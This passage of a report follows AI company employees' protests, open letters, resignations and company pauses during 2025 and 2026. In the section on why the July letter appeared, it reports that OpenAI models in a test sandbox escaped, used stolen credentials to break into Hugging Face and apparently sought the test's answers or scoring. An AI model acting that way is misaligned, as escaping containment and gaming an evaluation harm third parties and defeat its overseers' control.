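*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, another online essay, argues against this approach. It objects to persuading each side that the other wants to destroy it, but not to conflict itself, which people can resolve to everyone's benefit. If Alice becomes convinced that Bob wants the exact opposite of everything she wants, she will stop looking for a deal that helps them both. A conditional pause is such a deal, and because it requires rival companies and governments to believe each other's promises, it is harder to agree on if they expect only treachery.

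Some readers replied that a company may already be hostile to people who treat it as a partner. If it is endangering them, they lose by staying polite, and threatening it in return may force it to negotiate. Anger can also move people at risk to act. One reader compared AI developers to a scientist performing life-threatening experiments on people without their consent, and thought no compromise with the developers was possible.

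Another reader proposed condemning what employees do without calling them evil people. An engineer who is told that her project is reckless can change projects, but if she is told that she is a murderer, she may decide that her critics can't be reasoned with, and people who might have persuaded her may decide the same about her. One commenter thought such accusations were already driving away AI researchers, but gave no figures. King and his colleagues' surveys offer slightly better evidence, since they did not find that anger made sympathetic employees intend to act.

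Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has defended being a moderate, someone who seeks limited safety measures and works with the companies to get them. He thought radicals often treated AI companies as "faceless bogeymen", while a moderate needs to understand how each company's politics affect what its safety staff can do. A person demanding a complete halt can ignore such details. Moderates also need them to convince informed employees, who will notice if an argument gets their company wrong.

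A PauseAI volunteer who used to work in machine learning disputed this picture of activists. He said that a recent campaign about Google DeepMind had concerned particular testing promises the company had broken, and that the organisers had considered how its staff would feel. But he admitted that since becoming an activist he had struggled to have real two-way conversations with people at the leading companies, which he called a trade-off. His is only one case, but he had no reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of his own choice, so his account is some of the better evidence that a campaign can lose its contacts inside companies by protesting.

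The volunteer still wanted both approaches, with protesters making demands in public while others talked to employees. He thought radicals might prepare an audience for the moderates. One commenter on Shlegeris's argument suggested that one person could do some of both, by donating to PauseAI or marching with an uncontroversial sign while caring what well-informed people at Anthropic thought. Another commenter, in the discussion of enmity, offered to talk kindly to anyone doing or considering research to make AI more powerful and explain why they shouldn't.

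This division of work depends partly on whether employees can tell the groups apart. Trazzi tried to combine the roles, cursing the chief executives at the July march but telling a newspaper that the problem was not evil companies. Elmore's position is at least easier to understand, because an employee who wants to help her knows what to do, although Elmore is also asking for the most that anyone could ask of an employee.

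### The appeal to employees, objection by objection

The appeal published before the July march addressed reasons employees might have for staying away, beginning with the concern that attending could harm their careers. Its author replied that an employer was unlikely to reject someone because a background check showed she had attended a protest, but made an exception for people with strong evidence that their influence depended on one particular job. The advice seems reasonable for a legal Saturday march with a police escort, but it was a judgement unsupported by data. Google's dismissals in 2024 followed sit-ins in its own offices, which were a much more direct challenge than a march.

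The advice probably reassured employees less by October, after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with outside experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Neither OpenAI's explanation nor theirs involved a protest, but the dismissals gave employees deciding whether to appear on camera a recent reason to worry about how their company might respond.

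The author was more cautious about the risk of being photographed. California's Labor Code protects some political activity, but the appeal warned that an employee's own terms might leave her with little protection, and DeepMind's London staff could not rely on Californian law. The author therefore suggested that employees agree to attend on condition that colleagues came too. If ten came, the story would be about employees in general rather than any one of them. This works like the minimum-signature letter from Granovetter's model, but it is less secure because a letter's organisers can withhold the names until enough people have signed, whereas anyone who has agreed to march can still lose their nerve on the morning.

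An employee might also feel that she was protesting against her own company. According to the appeal, she would instead be supporting an aim that her company already shared in principle. That was a fair account of Hassabis's position, given his remark in January, but it was harder to maintain once the crowd was swearing at Amodei and Altman.

The author had a stronger answer to the charge of hypocrisy. Nurses and artists at the march could say they were afraid of AI, the author argued, but only an employee could say that she understood these systems, was helping to build them and still wanted everyone to slow down. Elmore would draw the opposite conclusion, that someone who really believed this would leave. The conditional demand makes the employee's position easier to defend. If she believes the real risk falls in the middle range of Grace's game, where holding back makes sense only if the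 other side does too, she can consistently work at an AI company and ask for a joint pause. She would find it harder to defend herself at Reichstadter's hunger strike, since he wanted her company to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

The last worry concerned the other protesters. The author expected chants of "Quit Your Job" and worse, and called them a normal part of building a coalition. Scott Alexander thought about half the participants would come from the AI safety community and half from groups such as opponents of data centres, and he saw no way to avoid this. Others thought the drawbacks too great. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer he feared that a badly run popular movement would lose sight of extinction and waste its experts' credibility. The appeal answered that if people who cared about nuance stayed home, only the noise would be left. Another protester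 wrote of having expected anger and simplification at PauseAI's British events. The events were loud at times and some of the talking points were too simple, but the protester met thoughtful people and was glad to have gone.

It is hard to tell how many employees the appeal persuaded. Financial Express and Hindustan Times both mention people from the AI industry in the crowd, but neither says how many there were or how many worked for the companies on the route. Aleesa Carbo, a marcher named by Hindustan Times, was a student in a research programme whose graduates often go on to firms such as Anthropic, so she was more a potential recruit than an insider ally. The staff letter published the same month had more than twice as many signatures as the highest estimate of the crowd's size. Many employees were evidently willing to ask for slower development, so their absence from the march is poor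 evidence that they disagreed with it.

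## Silence, letters and resignations among AI company employees, 2025–2026

In September 2025, ten months before the July march, AI safety researchers argued publicly about why so few of them said what they thought of the race they worked in. An online essay urged researchers at AI companies to say publicly that a worldwide halt would be better than carrying on. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined, and Nate Soares tried to change his mind. Soares runs the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had just co-written a book calling for a global ban on superintelligence.

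One of Nanda's reasons was that he disagreed with the demand. He doubted that governments would agree on a ban or carry one out competently, and he did not think the technical problem was hopeless without one. He also expected a public statement to reduce his influence. It would achieve nothing if nobody noticed it, and if people did notice, senior managers might start to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. He thought this had already happened to some extent after the upheavals at OpenAI.

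Company media rules also discourage employees from speaking frankly. According to Nanda, large companies let employees give interviews if they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and press offices often insist on the right to edit podcasts. An employee who called the whole industry reckless in an interview would probably lose permission to give more, and would risk being fired only if they kept giving them anyway. He thought internal memos and chat channels were a better way to influence colleagues, but said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, called for a halt.

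Soares accepted that 50 might be too many to hope for, but thought a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Elected officials had told him they noticed when company researchers never asked for everyone, themselves included, to be stopped. He thought the researchers' silence helped make the race look normal, much as George Ball's tolerated objections had done for the war in Vietnam. If a researcher could keep her job and her interviews only by hiding her view that everyone should be stopped, he thought she should resign and explain why.

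A former OpenAI employee said he had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly even when he hardly cared whether he kept his job. But an Anthropic employee who worked on making models more powerful wrote that a worldwide moratorium would be an improvement, and that saying so at work had done him little harm. An outsider therefore can't tell whether silence at an AI company comes from fear, calculation or disagreement.

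The law protects only some of what these employees say. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred AI developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, but only if their job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Other employees still have the state's general protection for people who report lawbreaking. In the European Union, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. These laws give little protection to an engineer who says on a podcast that the AI race is reckless, because she is giving the public an opinion, not reporting a violation to a regulator.

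### Backing a rival against the Pentagon

Early in 2026, employees at Google and OpenAI publicly supported their competitor Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, they asked their own leaders to keep to the same limits. As the title suggests, they feared that the Pentagon would play the companies off against one another.

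That is roughly what happened, as OpenAI and Google both accepted terms like those Anthropic had rejected. The letter cannot have caused Anthropic's position, which came first, but knowing that rivals' engineers agreed may have made the position easier to hold. The letter did not change the outcome at Google or OpenAI.

The dispute was also a small test of what happens when one company holds back alone. Anthropic gave up business that its rivals then accepted, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Employees who wanted their company to slow down for safety reasons could reasonably conclude that rival companies had to slow down at the same time. Sympathetic employees at those companies had not been able to arrange this.

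### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that AI systems might soon do AI research by themselves, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need to buy time, but competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone.

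The letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although some news reports described it as a call for slower development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signers and said they did not want a pause. The signers also did not ask the companies to promise anything, whereas Trazzi's marchers had asked each chief executive to promise to stop if the others did.

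The appeal to Washington had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total passed 1,290 by 30 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. About six in seven of those 1,324 were therefore on the list on the first day. The organisers had probably gathered most of the names privately, which, as in Granovetter's model, spares each signer the risk of going first. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

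Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers, 267 people, stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the programmer akrolsmir (2026) published as *Pacing the Frontier*. Outsiders can't check those names and must trust the organisers. One OpenAI employee appears only as "roon", his online pseudonym. He said he had signed with his real name but the organisers preferred the pseudonym, so they apparently knew who he was.

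Of the 1,134 signatures, 533 came from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes rough percentages from Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signature count that evening by its number of employees on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and the totals include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, but the difference between the companies is large. Mowshowitz also noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Scott Alexander had worried in 2022 that pressure would work best on the companies that were already the most careful, and a disproportionate share of the signatures came from Anthropic, one of those companies.

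The people on the list agreed on little else. They included Joe Carlsmith, whom Elmore had called a sellout for joining Anthropic, and Sofia Liguori, who had demonstrated against DeepMind's military work. In the comments akrolsmir copied, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Swante Scholz of Google was one of the few to criticise an employer directly. He wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

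Nanda signed too, telling readers that having the option of changing pace was obviously good. The letter did not disprove his guess that no more than 50 employees would call for a halt, because the thousand who signed had asked for something much milder that even he could support. Soares thought the letter played down the danger. He compared its opening, which promises a "dramatically better future" that is "not guaranteed", to engineers praising the commute over a bridge that many experts expected to collapse.

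Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought that anything blunter would have lost signatures. Signers did not have to believe that AI might kill everyone or that it was time to slow down. Szilard faced the same choice in 1945 and weakened his petition to keep his colleagues' support. In his final text, he still asked the president to hold back from a particular act, whereas a government could grant everything requested in *Pacing the Frontier* without any company training a smaller model.

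### Why the letter came in July

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. The models were taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. According to Nolan, they escaped through a previously unknown flaw, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems, apparently in search of the test's answers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research model. Hugging Face had caught the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on their own, had joined the attack. It thought they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

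The letter was probably in negotiation before the breach, because scientists at four rival companies are unlikely to have agreed on a text in seven days. Employees can organise quickly in a crisis, as OpenAI's staff did when they collected 747 names over a long weekend in 2023, but they all worked at one company and wanted their chief executive back. The letter also does not mention the breach, and it is about automated AI research, not escaped models. Wildeford did think the breach had sharpened the signers' worries.

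Anthropic's publications fit the letter's wording better. In June the company published research on how far its models were already helping to build their successors. By Nolan's account, it argued that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace that acceleration, almost word for word what the July letter says. The Next Web describes the letter as building on Anthropic's June call for a verifiable way to pause. Anthropic's large share of the signatures also suggests a link between the letter and the company's publications.

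There is little sign that the march of 11 July affected the letter. The marchers addressed chief executives, while the signers addressed Washington, and neither Nolan nor The Next Web mentions the march in explaining the letter's origins. Protesters may have made the idea of a pause more familiar to some signers over the previous year, but that could not explain why the letter appeared in July. Most likely, Anthropic's June research supplied the argument, and the breach then made employees more willing to sign and journalists more likely to pay attention. The dates of the signatures would be a good test, since a rush of names after 21 July would suggest that the breach played a larger part.

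### Dissent or company policy

Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed the letter. So did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead OpenAI's research; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. An Anthropic engineer who signed after that was agreeing with her chief executive, and took much less risk than the employees who had backed SB 1047 against their companies' lobbyists.

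On the day Zhao signed, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and said that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". The 62 Meta employees on the first-day list were therefore closer to dissenters than most of the Anthropic employees who signed. The people who signed anonymously may also have been afraid, although some perhaps just wanted to avoid hostile strangers online, or signed before they knew that their leaders would sign too.

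Executives could use such a letter to look responsible while leaving the decision to a government that was unlikely to act. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Other critics suspected that the big companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller rivals, though The Next Web notes that nobody has proved that motive.

The signers answered Sinofsky that a company which stops alone hands the lead to somebody less careful. This is reasonable in the middle range of Grace's game, but it does not explain why the executives left out the conditional pause that Trazzi had been requesting since the previous autumn. A company that promises to stop if its rivals do loses nothing when they refuse. The executives could reply that such a promise means little until companies can check on one another, and the signers asked for the means to do that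 in their letter. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree to, as Stephanie Chan of Google commented. An executive could still have made the promise conditional on solving both problems.

The letter probably helped most by showing people at different companies that others shared their concern. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help create this "common knowledge". Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people at every company, in America and China, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. Companies' endorsement of the letter made it weaker as a protest, but gave nervous employees good reason to think they could raise the subject at work.

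### Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. On 8 September he resigned and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Unlike most earlier defectors, he had helped make the models more powerful, so a company could not easily dismiss him as a safety specialist who had lost an internal argument.

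Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff sounded calmer in the press than in private. Soares had made a similar complaint a year earlier. According to the translation of Coxon's posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first.

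His request to his former colleagues was milder than Elmore's. He asked them to "call for different conditions", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports, but did not tell them all to quit. He thought that the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace, but that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. He accepted that his own departure would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. The loss of his labour surely would not, since Anthropic had plenty of other researchers.

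Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. In the 2025 exchange, Soares had already named Hubinger as proof that an Anthropic employee could say such things and keep his job. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

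Both admirers and critics called Coxon a whistleblower. He rejected the label because he had revealed no company secrets and had only said in public what researchers said to one another, as he explained in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. In this report's terms, he was a defector. Some supporters of faster AI development saw his exit as part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon said he had decided alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Researchers at non-profits quickly spread his posts, so outsiders helped an unknown engineer find an audience, whether or not anybody planned it.

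Coxon's warning also brought PauseAI far more recruits than the Hugging Face attack had. The attack had shown what the models could do, but it was a technical story about a company most people had never heard of. Coxon told the public that the people in charge were frightened. His success is one case against Nanda's view that little-known researchers can add nothing to warnings from famous scientists. However, other employees had resigned with public warnings before him and attracted far less notice, and he spoke after a summer of alarming news.

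### Pauses, promises and dismissals

Several companies paused some of their work in 2026, but the sequence of events suggests that employees and protesters were not responsible for all of these pauses. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, and cut off its own researchers' access to it. The company described these steps as a response to the incident. They had little commercial effect because OpenAI had never meant to release the model.

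OpenAI next paused training, which Altman said the breach had forced it to do, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt, announced on 18 August, to some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. The company delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. By early September, AI companies had also paused some evaluations to add monitoring, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

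All of these pauses had a practical purpose. A company whose models have just attacked another company needs to find out how they escaped, and it has to satisfy its lawyers and customers. Worried employees may have argued for a longer halt or a more thorough investigation, but outsiders cannot tell without internal documents. Even if no one had signed a letter or marched to its office, OpenAI would have had strong reasons to stop and repair its safeguards.

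| Step in 2026 | Most direct cause | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI deactivates a research model, July | Hugging Face attack | Researchers lose access to one model |
| OpenAI and Anthropic endorse *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Letter from staff and executives | Public position only |
| OpenAI pauses some training, summer | Hugging Face attack, by Altman's account | Some work delayed by weeks |
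| Companies pause some evaluations, by early September | Need for better monitoring | Some tests delayed |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise outside evaluators more access, September | Several pressures at once | Closer outside scrutiny |

The September promises are the hardest to explain. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to coordinate its pace. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Hindustan Times presents the chief executives' sudden agreement as a response to the alarm Coxon had caused, which is plausible because Amodei replied to Coxon publicly.

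But others had pressed for the same thing before Coxon spoke. On 4 September three state legislators who had written AI safety laws (Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California) asked the companies to agree on a common pace. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called the behaviour of OpenAI's agents a "warning shot". The California State Senate's announcement of the letter also cited GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Amodei had already signed a letter about pacing in July. Coxon may therefore have affected the timing of the executives' statements more than their content.

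Outside evaluators could make a company's safety claims easier to check, so this was a real concession, whoever prompted it. It was not the conditional pause that the marchers wanted, and it did not require either company to delay training its next model. In the outcome classes used here, the incidents briefly delayed some projects, and employees and campaigners together may have helped to modify how the companies let outsiders examine their work.

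Signing *Pacing the Frontier* gave employees little protection. Jasmine Wang signed the letter in July, when OpenAI was praising its aims, and was one of the three safety researchers the company dismissed later in the autumn. Nothing suggests that OpenAI dismissed her for signing. The letter had let Anthropic's staff avoid choosing whether to oppose their own company, but by November they faced that choice, when Wiblin asked them to oppose its draft of a federal AI law.
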